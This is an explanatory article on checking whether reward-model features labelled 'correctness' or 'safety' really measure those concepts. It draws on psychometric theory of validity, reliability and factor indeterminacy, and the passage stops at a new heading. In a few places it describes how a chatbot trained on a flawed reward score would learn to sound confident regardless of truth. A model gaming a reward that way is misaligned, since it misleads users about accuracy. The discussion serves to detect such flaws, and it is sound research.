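# Validating that learned reward features measure the concepts humans intend

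## Reward models, learned features and what validity means

A reward model is a machine-learning system that takes a prompt and a proposed answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like that answer. People cannot grade every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them and train the chatbot on the model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its main weakness is that the chatbot learns to write whatever scores well, including answers that score well for a bad reason.

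A reward model's single score doesn't show why an answer received it. Researchers therefore look for quantities inside the model, or among its outputs, that represent individual properties of an answer. They label these learned reward features with names such as "correctness", "safety" or "helpfulness". To label a feature "safety" is to claim that it measures safety. Psychologists have argued about such claims for more than seventy years, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They call a concept that can't be observed directly a construct, and they call a score valid if it measures the construct its label names.

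### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Most developers then assume a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which every answer has a score r and the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the answers they chose. The probabilities depend only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 7 means little by itself.

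The network that produces r is usually a language model with a new last layer. A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and then converts the final list into a probability for each possible next word. A reward model replaces that conversion with a reward head, which Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, writes as

r = w·h + b

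Here h is the list of activations at the end of the answer (4,096 numbers in one of the models Nadaf studied), w is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a constant. The dot means to multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the predicted preference for A over B depends only on w·(h(A) − h(B)). Anything about a text that moves h in the direction of w raises the score. The training objective has no explicit term for correctness, tone or any other property.

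### Four kinds of learned feature

The most direct way to get a labelled feature is to train one. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM by freezing an existing reward model that had learned from comparisons and fitting 19 linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets. These outputs, called attribute heads, have names such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, verbosity and code readability. A small network takes the prompt as input and sets the weights for combining the 19 outputs into one score, so that safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a maths problem.

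ArmoRM's "correctness" head learned from ratings by 200 annotators based in the United States, while its "truthfulness" head learned from ratings by GPT-4, a language model. Wang and colleagues thought the two objectives were quite similar but kept them separate because the judges had followed different rubrics. ArmoRM's "correctness" score is therefore first a prediction of the rating that one group of people would give under one set of instructions.

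Researchers can also look for a concept in a network that was not trained to predict it. They run texts with known labels, such as correct and incorrect answers, through the frozen model, record the activations and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to them. A linear probe is another weighted sum, s = u·h + c, whose weights u define a direction in the space of activations. The usual evidence for a probe is decodability, its accuracy on labelled examples not used in training. A common measure is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ArmoRM's heads are mathematically the same as linear probes, and Wang and colleagues call their fitting "linear probing", but the heads' outputs also feed the final score.

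Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from pairs of contrasting texts and measured how closely each aligned with the reward weights w, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the Skywork reward model, the direction for confidence scored 0.26 and the direction for hedging scored 0.25. Confidence and hedging are near opposites in ordinary speech, yet both directions point towards higher reward. We cannot tell from these figures whether the model rewards both or whether all six directions, which scored between 0.25 and 0.34, share something other than the labelled concepts, such as fuller or more fluent prose.

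With heads and probes the label comes before the feature. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order. It is a second network, trained to rebuild h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant vector

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is active on a given text. In the version Nadaf's library uses, all but a fixed number of the f's are zero. Researchers name each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. Substituting this sum into the reward head splits the score by feature too, with each feature contributing f × (w·d). For example, if a feature fires on flat assertions with strength 2 and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with w, it adds 0.6 to the reward. The split is approximate because the dictionary only approximately reconstructs h. Nadaf sets out this formula but had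 not yet run the experiment.

A robot carrying a coffee mug might need features for the efficiency of its path, the tilt of the mug and the distance from its user's belongings. It learns a reward function over these features from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 100 papers on such features, some hand-written and some learned by neural networks. It proposes scoring a robot's features by how well a linear map can recover the human's features from them, with a penalty for size to discourage irrelevant features. The recovery term is close to decodability, but unlike decodability it sums over every situation the robot could meet. Real data cover only some of those situations, and within them an irrelevant property may almost always accompany a relevant one.

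### Correctness or confident tone

A feature that a researcher has labelled "correctness" might be high on right answers and low on wrong ones. But if the right answers in the available data mostly sound confident and the wrong ones mostly hedge, the feature may be tracking tone. Confident tone is then a nuisance attribute, meaning a property that is correlated with the construct (here, correctness) but distinct from it.

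Klein (2026) studies ordinary language models in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, but a short argument from the paper also applies to reward models. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let N be 1 for a confident tone and 0 for a hesitant one. The table compares a score based only on correctness with one that mixes in tone at a weight of 0.6 (any weight between 0 and 1 would work). The last column shows a score based only on tone.

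| Answer | C | C + 0.6N | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Correct, hesitant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, confident | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed score and the pure score both rank every correct answer above every wrong one, so correctness can be decoded perfectly from either, and more test data of the same kind will not distinguish them. But rewriting a hesitant answer in a confident voice raises the mixed score by 0.6 and leaves the pure score unchanged. A chatbot trained on the mixed score would therefore be rewarded for sounding confident, whether or not it was right.

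The tone-only score can predict raters' choices well, though it should be easier to catch because it gives a confident falsehood full marks. Suppose 90% of correct answers are confident, 90% of wrong ones are hesitant, and raters always choose the correct answer. In pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, tone alone picks the correct answer 81% of the time, picks the wrong one 1% of the time and ties 18% of the time. With ties broken at random, it predicts 90% of the raters' choices. For comparison, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Pairs matched in tone would expose the tone-only score, but they become rarer as the correlation between tone and correctness strengthens, and they would not expose the mixture at all. Factor analysis has a related difficulty called factor indeterminacy. If confident phrasing also sways the raters, a feature that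 tracks only correctness would predict their choices less well than one that also tracks tone.

Length has already caused this kind of problem. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives correlated highly with verbosity, so they subtracted from each objective a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to make the remaining correlation zero on a reference dataset. This correction requires a known nuisance variable and a way to measure it, and none of ArmoRM's 19 objectives measures how confident a response sounds. Nadaf tested whether reward models favour a confident tone and found that ArmoRM rewarded it while Skywork penalised it, but the test used only two pairs of texts, which is too few to generalise from.

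### Reliability is not validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the psychologists' vocabulary to machine learning. They separate the construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns observations into numbers. They also note that computer scientists mostly check whether a model predicts well on new data, whereas quantitative social scientists check reliability and validity. In one of their cases, American hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need of extra care, and used models that predicted future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had run up different costs in the past from white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care, so a model could predict costs very accurately and still misjudge need. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach draw on, found that only 18% of the patients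 one such model selected were Black.

Reliability is consistency when someone repeats the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness. Teaching does not change that much in a year, so the measure was unreliable. Edwards (2003), in *Construct Validation in Organizational Behavior Research*, sets out the classical formula. An observed score X is the sum of a true score τ and a random error e, and

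reliability = variance of τ / variance of X

The term "true score" is misleading. A true score is the average of infinitely many repetitions of a measurement, and as Edwards points out, it includes any error that recurs every time. If the feature labelled "correctness" adds 0.6 for confident tone every time, the 0.6 counts as part of the true score. The feature can therefore have a reliability of 1 and still measure correctness inaccurately.

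Scoring the same text again with a frozen reward model is nearly worthless as a repetition, because the score is the same apart from rounding. A researcher has to vary something else, such as the training run or the sample of labelled texts. According to Edwards, agreement between measures that share a method shows reliability, whereas agreement between different methods shows convergent validity. Two probes fitted to the same raters' labels share a method, so their agreement is little evidence that they are correct. Agreement between a probe and an independent panel of fact-checkers is stronger evidence. The probe also needs discriminant validity, which means that its scores should not correlate strongly with measures of other constructs. Psychologists often examine convergent and discriminant validity together in a table of correlations called the multitrait–multimethod matrix.

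### Three accounts of validity

Although psychologists agree fairly well about reliability, they disagree about what validity is, and the disagreement affects what a researcher would have to do before labeling a feature "correctness".

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, start from the case where no single criterion can settle what a test measures. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, so the investigator gathers more evidence. The test correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, though a measure of ambition presumably would. The anxiety interpretation is credible because this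 pattern fits a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call the theory's system of laws a nomological network. The network gives the construct its meaning, and at least some of its laws must involve observable things.

On this account, a researcher would have to write the network down before testing the feature. The network might predict that the feature rises with the verdicts of fact-checkers, falls when someone alters a figure in a calculation, and does not change when someone rewrites a true sentence with more hedging. Other people must also be able to accept or reject the network. If one user means factual accuracy by "correctness" and another also wants completeness, the same evidence can persuade only one of them.

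Human ratings have no final authority in this scheme. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted it over that sense because it gave more regular laws. A correctness feature could in principle come to be trusted over its raters in the same way, but disagreeing with them is not enough; it would have to do better on other evidence, such as proofs or documents. The weakness of the account, which Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge, is that a construct's meaning is underdetermined when its network has few links. If the network specifies only that the feature rises with right answers and human approval, a feature that tracks confident tone would also fit it in much of the data.

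Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a judgement about what people infer from scores and how they use them, rather than a property of the test itself. Scores can fail in two main ways. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of the construct, as a correctness feature would if it responded to arithmetic slips but not to false citations. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores. For example, if a correctness feature responded to confident tone, assertive answers would score too high and careful ones too low. Messick warns that what counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of "mathematical power" should measure. Likewise, tone is irrelevant to whether a claim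 is true, but it would matter for a feature labelled "honesty about uncertainty".

Following Messick, a researcher has to state what a feature will be used for. If people use it to sort answers for human review, they can tolerate some influence from tone because a reviewer sees each answer afterwards. That influence matters more if they use the feature to train a chatbot, since training will push the chatbot towards whatever raises the feature's score. Messick also counts the consequences of use as evidence, though he distinguishes harm caused by a faulty measure from harm that follows from an accurate one. Whether a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings, which psychologists call measurement invariance, remains an open empirical question for as long as people use the score. Jacobs and Wallach built partly on Messick when they divided construct validity into seven aspects, including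 content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity and the consequences of use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that act as judges, which are a different kind of system from reward models even when they do the same job.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation should study the process by which the attribute affects the score, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. For the correctness feature, that means changing an answer's correctness, for example by replacing a wrong date with the right one and leaving the rest of the sentence alone. The feature should rise, and the next step is to trace how the change travels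 through the network. A feature that responds only to tone fails this test, however strongly it correlates with correctness. The requirement that the attribute exist also matters for reward features, because "helpfulness" may refer to a loose collection of things rather than a single attribute, unlike whether an answer gives the right date of a battle.

The mixed score seems to pass both conditions, because correctness exists and changes in it cause changes in C + 0.6N. The conditions, as stated, don't rule out a second cause, such as tone. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) defend a related causal account in *Rethinking psychological measurement* and ask for a causal relationship "of sufficient strength". This helps, though someone still has to decide how much tone is too much. They also distinguish the validity a procedure could have in the abstract from the validity a particular set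 of scores has. The same feature might measure correctness quite well on short factual answers, which differ mainly in whether a date is right, but mostly pick up tone on long persuasive essays.

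## Why fitting a model does not settle what its features mean

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman tried to explain why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, influences all their marks. Nobody could observe g, so he inferred it from the correlations between the marks, and his method grew into factor analysis. Researchers who look for correctness inside a reward model face a similar task, because they want to infer an unobserved property that underlies ratings, preferences and activations. A century of argument over factor analysis has shown that such an inference leaves much unsettled, even when the model fits perfectly and the data are unlimited.

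### The common factor model

The model is one equation:

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is a list of p observed variables, such as marks in p school subjects. The shorter list ξ (the Greek letter xi) holds m unobserved variables, the common factors. Λ is a table of loadings, which give how strongly each observed variable depends on each factor, and ε is the remainder specific to each observed variable, including measurement noise. The model requires ε to be uncorrelated with the factors. In its usual form, it also requires the entries of ε to be uncorrelated with one another, so that the factors account for all the correlations among the observed variables. An observed variable with a non-zero loading on a factor is an indicator of that factor.

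Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, works through a test with four items that load on one factor at 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so the first two items correlate at 0.48 and the last two at 0.20. A researcher estimates the loadings from such correlations, then asks what ability would matter a great deal for the first item and less for the fourth. In Johnson's example, it might be the ability to rotate objects mentally. For a reward model, the indicators might be several raters' verdicts on an answer, a fact-checker's verdict and the result of running the answer's code, and the researcher would hope that the factor behind them was correctness.

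Steiger's *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* describes a hierarchy of quantities that the factor analysis equation may fail to determine. The variances of the noise terms may not be unique, although they almost always are when there are enough variables for each factor. The loadings may not be unique even when the noise variances are. After a researcher has fixed both, the factors themselves are still not unique.

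### Rotated features give the same rewards

The trouble with loadings has a direct counterpart in reward models. Suppose a model computes its score from a list of features z as r = w·z. Take any rotation H, which is a matrix that turns the space of features about its origin without stretching it, and replace the features with Hz and the weights with Hw. Then

(Hw)·(Hz) = w·(HᵀH)z = w·z

because HᵀH is the identity matrix for any rotation. Every answer keeps its reward, so every pair of answers keeps its predicted preference.

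The mixed score C + 0.6N, where C stands for correctness and N for confident tone, can also be written using different features. Rotating the two features by 45 degrees gives (C + N)/√2 and (N − C)/√2, and changes the weights from 1 and 0.6 to about 1.13 and −0.28. The score stays the same. In the original description, the model rewards correctness and confident tone separately. After the rotation, it rewards a feature that is highest for answers that are correct and confident, and slightly penalises one that is highest for answers that are confident but wrong. Because both descriptions give every answer the same score, no preference that a rater could express would favour one over the other. Any invertible matrix can replace the rotation if the weights change to compensate, but rotations also keep uncorrelated features of equal variance uncorrelated.

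Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, show the same thing for the factor model. If P is a rotation, then x = Λξ + ε = (ΛP)(Pᵀξ) + ε, so ΛP is an equally good table of loadings for the rotated factors Pᵀξ. When the factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, the rotated factors have exactly the same distribution as the originals, so no amount of data on x can distinguish them. They also point out that, in general, two generative models can assign the same probabilities to all data while having completely different internal mechanisms.

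A trained reward model computes one particular list of activations h rather than a rotated one, but the preferences it learned from did not determine that orientation. A network whose last layer produced Hh, with reward weights Hw, would have fitted those preferences equally well. The orientation must come from something else, such as the architecture, the random starting values or the model's earlier training on text.

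### What preference data do identify

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what the comparisons determine. For each prompt and each pair of answers that raters compare, the data contain a probability that one answer beats the other. If some assignment of scores reproduces all these probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, training a flexible enough model on unlimited data recovers the probabilities exactly, and therefore also the scores, up to an arbitrary constant.

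If real preferences don't fit the formula, training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones on average, with more weight on pairs that raters compare more often. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For example, if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% preference in every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the raters were indifferent.

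Even a perfect fit can put tone into the score. Developers sometimes produce the preferred answers with one generator and the rejected answers with another. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two generators write independently of each other, the Bradley–Terry score of an answer is

r = log(probability that the good generator writes it / probability that the bad generator writes it)

Suppose the good generator sounds confident 80% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time, whatever else the answer contains. If two answers differ only in tone, the confident one scores log(0.8/0.4) − log(0.2/0.6), or about 1.8 points, higher, which gives a predicted preference of 86%. The reward model fits its data correctly, because confident answers do win more often in it. But the comparisons contain no information about whether anyone intended to reward confidence.

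### Assumptions that fix the rotation

Statisticians can remove the freedom to rotate by adding assumptions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains why the normal distribution causes the difficulty. A normal distribution with a mean of zero depends only on its covariances. With n variables, the roughly n²/2 different covariances give too few equations to solve for the n² mixing weights.

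If the factors are independent and not normally distributed, the data contain more information than the covariances, and independent component analysis uses it to recover the factors. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves, so the method searches for the combinations of observed variables that look least normal. The basic version assumes linear mixing, as many factors as observed variables, and no noise. It recovers the factors in arbitrary units, which matters little. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, independence and non-normality are no longer enough, and Hyvärinen and colleagues report that researchers then need further structure, such as a time series or an observed variable that changes the distribution of the factors.

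Independence is a poor assumption for correctness and tone. In the earlier example, tone matched correctness in 90% of answers, so the two correlate at 0.8 if half the answers are correct. A method that assumes independent sources returns uncorrelated ones, so it cannot recover both correctness and tone. It would have to split the data some other way, and the researcher would get no warning that neither part matched the intended concept.

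Sparsity is the other common assumption. Moran and Aragam describe a version in which every factor has at least two anchor features, observed variables that depend on that factor alone. A rotation would spread an anchor's loading over several factors, so only the original orientation satisfies the assumption. The researcher does not have to know in advance which variables are the anchors. If the factor is correctness, an anchor would be a check that responds only to whether an answer is right. A researcher with good reason to believe that two such checks exist would already have done much of the validation.

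Sparse autoencoders are instead trained on the assumption that only a few features are active on any one text. This favours some sets of directions over others, although training from different random starting points can produce different sets. The favoured directions need not match human concepts, because people may well use concepts, such as helpfulness, that apply to some degree to nearly every answer.

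Probes and attribute heads avoid the rotation problem more simply, because the labels determine the direction. However, anything besides the intended concept that sways the labelers also affects the direction.

### Many factors fit the same loadings

Suppose the added assumptions hold, there is only one factor, so there is nothing to rotate, and the researcher knows the loadings and noise variances exactly. The factor itself is still not uniquely determined. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces how this was discovered. The mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed out in a review of *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman's 1927 book on g, that many different variables could serve as g. In the 1930s Piaggio split g into a part that the tests determine and an arbitrary part, and showed that the arbitrary part disappears as the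 number of tests grows to infinity. In 1955 Louis Guttman extended the results to several correlated factors and proposed a numerical index of the problem. Psychometricians then largely ignored the problem until the 1970s.

The problem arises because the model has more unknowns than observations. Four test items supply four numbers for each person, but a model with one factor has five unknowns for each person: the factor ξ and four noise terms. At best, a researcher can estimate ξ with a weighted sum of the observed variables, ξ̂. The weights depend only on the loadings and noise variances, so the researcher can calculate them without observing ξ. If ξ has a variance of 1 and its correlation with ξ̂ is ρ, then ξ̂ has a variance of ρ², which is less than 1.

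To build a variable that satisfies the model, take the estimate and add something to make up the missing variance:

ξ′ = ξ̂ + u

The added part u can be any variable with variance 1 − ρ² that is unrelated to the observed data, such as the output of a random number generator. The new variable ξ′ has variance 1, as the model requires. Its covariance with each observed variable xⱼ equals the loading λⱼ, because ξ̂ already has that covariance and u adds nothing to it. Subtracting λⱼξ′ from each xⱼ therefore leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with ξ′ and with one another, so ξ′ meets all the model's conditions for a common factor of the data.

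In Johnson's four-item example, ρ² is about 0.74, so u has a variance of 0.26. Johnson compares two versions of u that reproduce the same test scores from the same loadings, one with a symmetric distribution and one with a long upper tail. If the factor stands for a human ability, the first implies that the ability is spread symmetrically about the average, while the second implies that a small group of people has an exceptional amount of it.

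Guttman's index measures how far apart two such factors can be. The most different pair comes from adding u in one case and subtracting it in the other:

ξ′ = ξ̂ + u and ξ″ = ξ̂ − u

Both have a variance of 1, so their correlation equals their covariance. The cross terms vanish because ξ̂ and u are uncorrelated, which leaves

γ = variance of ξ̂ − variance of u = ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

No pair can correlate less than this, because the two added parts each have variance 1 − ρ², so their covariance cannot be lower than −(1 − ρ²). Peeters also describes this geometrically, treating correlations as cosines of angles. The possible factors then lie on a cone around ξ̂, with the two most different ones on opposite sides. When each factor is 45 degrees from ξ̂, those two are 90 degrees apart and therefore uncorrelated.

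For one factor with p indicators and equal loadings λ, *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) derives the correlation between the factor and a score that weights all indicators equally. Its square is

ρ² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²)

With every loading at 0.5, this simplifies to ρ² = p/(p + 3), and Guttman's index becomes γ = (p − 3)/(p + 3).

| Indicators (p) | ρ² | ρ | γ |
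|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

With three indicators, the best estimate correlates at 0.71 with the factor, but two variables with no correlation at all could each be that factor. The same 2023 paper sets a minimum of 50% for the variance a factor score should share with the factor, and gives 80% or 90% as a more reasonable standard. With loadings of 0.5, it takes 12 indicators to reach 80% and 27 to reach 90%. At the 50% minimum γ is zero, and below it γ is negative. Johnson notes that many correlations in research on intelligence lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and that if ρ were in that range, γ would lie between −0.82 and −0.28. One candidate factor would then tend to be low for the people in whom the other was high.

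Collecting data on more people or more answers does not reduce factor indeterminacy. Steiger stresses that it is a property of the whole population and has nothing to do with sampling error. A developer who applies the same three checks to ten million answers will know the loadings very precisely, but γ will still be zero.

### One uncertain factor or many factors

Psychometricians accept this algebra but disagree about what it means. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that there is one factor and that people are merely uncertain about its value. He treated the factor as a random quantity with a prior distribution, which is updated by the test results to a posterior distribution centred on ξ̂ with a variance of 1 − ρ². In the example with three indicators, someone whose estimate is average would have a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 1.4 standard deviations of the factor. In Bartholomew's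 view, reporting that uncertainty resolves the problem.

Michael Maraun rejected this view in 1996, in a journal issue devoted to the dispute. Maraun argued that a common factor is anything that satisfies the model's equations, and that infinitely many variables do. A posterior distribution for "the" factor assumes that one of them is the real one, an idea that people bring to the model from outside. Others had long resisted that conclusion. McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, argued that a factor is uniquely defined and only its numerical value is undetermined. McDonald therefore dismissed Guttman's index as inconsistent with the model's basis in probability theory and preferred older measures, which do not lead to disturbing conclusions.

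Johnson proves that a researcher cannot simply drop u and declare ξ̂ to be the factor, because no weighted sum of the observed variables can be a common factor of them. Subtracting such a sum from the data in the proportions the loadings require leaves some correlation behind. A linear model can therefore provide either a common cause that accounts for all the correlations or scores that the data fully determine, but not both.

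Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should report the uncertainty, but does not think this removes the difficulty. The estimate ξ̂ has too little variance to be the factor, and its noise terms are correlated with it, contrary to the model. The spread of the posterior and the room for alternative factors are also the same quantity, 1 − ρ², so Bartholomew's description and Maraun's can be translated into each other.

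Bartholomew's interval is useful when a researcher already has good reason to think that the indicators measure correctness and wants to know how correct a particular answer is. Guttman's index is more useful when the label itself is in doubt, because it measures how far two concepts can diverge and still have the same loadings.

### When more indicators help

In the table, indeterminacy shrinks as the number of indicators grows. For one factor with uncorrelated noise the reason is visible in the formula

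1 − ρ² = 1 / (1 + Σ λⱼ²/ψⱼ)

where ψⱼ is the noise variance of indicator j. Each indicator adds its own ratio of signal to noise to the sum. A loading of 0.5 leaves a noise variance of 0.75, so each indicator in the table adds one third.

Peeters proves a general version for several factors, which may be correlated. As p grows without limit, the arbitrary part of every factor shrinks to nothing, so ρ and γ both approach 1. No finite number of indicators is enough to reach that point exactly. The theorem does not require normal distributions, but it has several other conditions:

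- The factor model must hold for the whole growing set of variables, with a known number of factors that stays finite.
- The loadings, noise variances and correlations between factors must already be identified, which includes having fixed the rotation.
- No factor may be a combination of the others, and every observed variable must contain some noise of its own.
- Each factor must keep a fixed share of the variables as its indicators, so that its own supply of indicators also grows without limit.
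- The non-zero loadings, adjusted for noise, must never fall below some positive minimum.
- An adjusted loading may be zero only because all the terms that make it up are zero, and not because they happen to cancel.

Peeters considers the last two conditions mild, but the minimum excludes some realistic cases. Suppose a researcher uses the best indicators first, and their signal-to-noise ratios are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum of these ratios never reaches 1, so ρ² never reaches one half. However many indicators the researcher adds, there will still be two candidate factors that are not positively correlated.

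Some methods push small loadings to zero to make a factor easier to interpret, but Peeters warns that this also makes the factor less determinate. If ten uncorrelated factors divide 300 indicators equally, with loadings of 0.5 and no overlap, each has 30 indicators and a γ of 0.82. Sparsity can therefore settle the rotation while widening the choice of factors. Peeters prefers to estimate dense loadings and then rotate them towards a simple pattern. Factors inferred from other factors are even less determinate, because there are usually few factors to infer them from. A general "quality" factor inferred from five attributes with loadings of 0.5 would have a γ of only 0.25.

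A more basic limit is that the resulting factor can depend on which indicators are added. Mulaik and McDonald (1978), in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, showed that an infinite series of further variables determines a unique factor for the whole series, but that another series can determine a different factor for the same original variables. For example, two teams might start from the same three checks of an answer, each with a loading of 0.5. One team adds hundreds of tests of factual accuracy, and the other adds hundreds of ratings of how authoritative the answer seems. Each extended set could fit a single, almost perfectly determinate factor. Since γ was zero for the original three checks, the two factors could be uncorrelated even though they account for those checks equally well.

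In a smaller case from Johnson, a researcher has four items about rotating objects in the mind and adds a fifth about finding one's way around a town. The factor might still be mental rotation, measured slightly better, or it might now be a broader spatial reasoning ability. Johnson suspects there may be no fact of the matter about which it is.

Defenders of factor analysis often reply that the original variables belong to an endless domain of similar ones, and that they mean the factor of that domain. Steiger objects that they never explain how to define such a domain without circularity. A variable belongs to the domain if it measures the factor, and the factor is whatever the variables in the domain measure. Peeters's theorem does not remove the circularity, since it assumes that the factor model holds for every variable that anyone will add. To avoid it, a researcher needs a reason independent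 of the correlations to count a variable as an indicator of correctness. A written definition of correctness could supply one, for example by including the result of a calculation and excluding how authoritative the answer seems.

### What carries over to reward features

A probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so each answer gets exactly one score. Steiger calls such a quantity a component. It stays within the space of the observed variables, whereas a common factor has to go beyond it. Attribute heads and sparse-autoencoder features are also functions of the activations, so their scores are equally definite. Learned reward features are therefore not common factors in this technical sense, and factor indeterminacy does not make them vague. It is still an open question which human concept each feature stands for.

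Guttman's algebra implies that if a feature's score correlates at ρ with correctness, some other property could correlate just as strongly with the score while its correlation with correctness is as low as 2ρ² − 1. This limit is about −0.02 when ρ is 0.7, 0.28 when it is 0.8, and 0.62 when it is 0.9. So a feature that correlates at 0.7 with fact-checkers' verdicts could also correlate at 0.7 with confident tone, even if tone and the verdicts were uncorrelated. Researchers are better placed than Spearman was, because they can have people rate tone and check whether this has happened. But such a check covers only the alternatives that someone has thought to measure.

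A reward model can have thousands of activations, but that does not ensure that a factor such as correctness is determinate. Peeters concludes that factor analysis is well suited to data with very many variables, but the theorem applies only to activations that are indicators of the factor in question. Activations that respond to tone, length or topic make those factors more determinate, but not correctness. The factor model also treats a factor as a cause of its indicators, and correctness depends partly on facts outside the text. If a network has never learned the date of a battle, correcting a wrong date may alter its activations no differently from replacing it with another wrong one.

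Peeters suggests a check on whether the factor model suits a set of data. The inverse of the covariance matrix (or a generalised inverse, if there is no ordinary one) should have values close to zero everywhere off its diagonal. Researchers could calculate this for a reward model's activations. Large off-diagonal values would mean that the activations do not behave like many separate indicators of a few factors, so researchers could not rely on the theorem. Values close to zero are necessary but not sufficient for the factor model to be right, and they would not show what the factors were.

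Even a fully determinate factor can be misnamed. Suppose 300 indicators each have a loading of 0.5 on the mixture C + 0.6N, where C is correctness and N is tone, plus independent noise. A one-factor model fits perfectly, with ρ² = 0.99 and γ = 0.98, which leaves almost no room for alternative factors. But the factor is the mixture, so naming it "correctness" would be wrong. If correctness and tone are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the factor correlates with correctness at 0.86, and adding more indicators of the same kind will not raise that correlation. If correctness and tone instead correlate at 0.8, the factor correlates with correctness at 0.97, and the misnaming is very hard to detect on ordinary data.

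This could plausibly happen with ArmoRM's 19 outputs. If each had a loading of 0.5 on one factor, γ would be 0.73, and a researcher might name the factor "quality", though "length" might fit the loadings just as well because the outputs correlate with verbosity. Because all 19 outputs are computed from the same frozen network, a twentieth would be another indicator of whatever errors the others share.

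Peeters cautions against the nominal fallacy, the belief that naming a factor explains it or establishes that it exists. For Peeters, treating a factor as real is justified if the factor model describes how the data arose and the resulting scores are useful, even if no one can put the factor into words. This is reasonable in medical imaging, where a factor can be useful without a name. But a developer who trains a chatbot on a feature labelled "correctness" is relying on that label being accurate. The feature's usefulness in predicting preferences doesn't show that it measures correctness, because tone alone can predict preferences well.

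A researcher can detect the mixture of correctness and tone by adding indicators of a different kind. Three hundred more verdicts from raters who are swayed by a confident tone would make the factor more determinate but no closer to correctness. If the answers contain code, the researcher could instead add two independent sets of automatic tests, whose results do not depend on how the explanation sounds. Unless tone and correctness are perfectly correlated, the tests will agree with the raters less than a single factor would predict from how well the tests agree with each other and the raters agree among themselves. The one-factor model will then no longer fit, which is evidence that something besides correctness affects the raters.

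## Human studies that specify the concept and check the feature

A feature's label needs support from outside the feature. A researcher who names a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly may label it "correctness" if those texts are confident and mostly right. Other texts that activate the feature will then seem to confirm the label. An independent account of correctness can come from a written definition, or from people who judge or label examples without seeing the feature.

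### Asking people what matters

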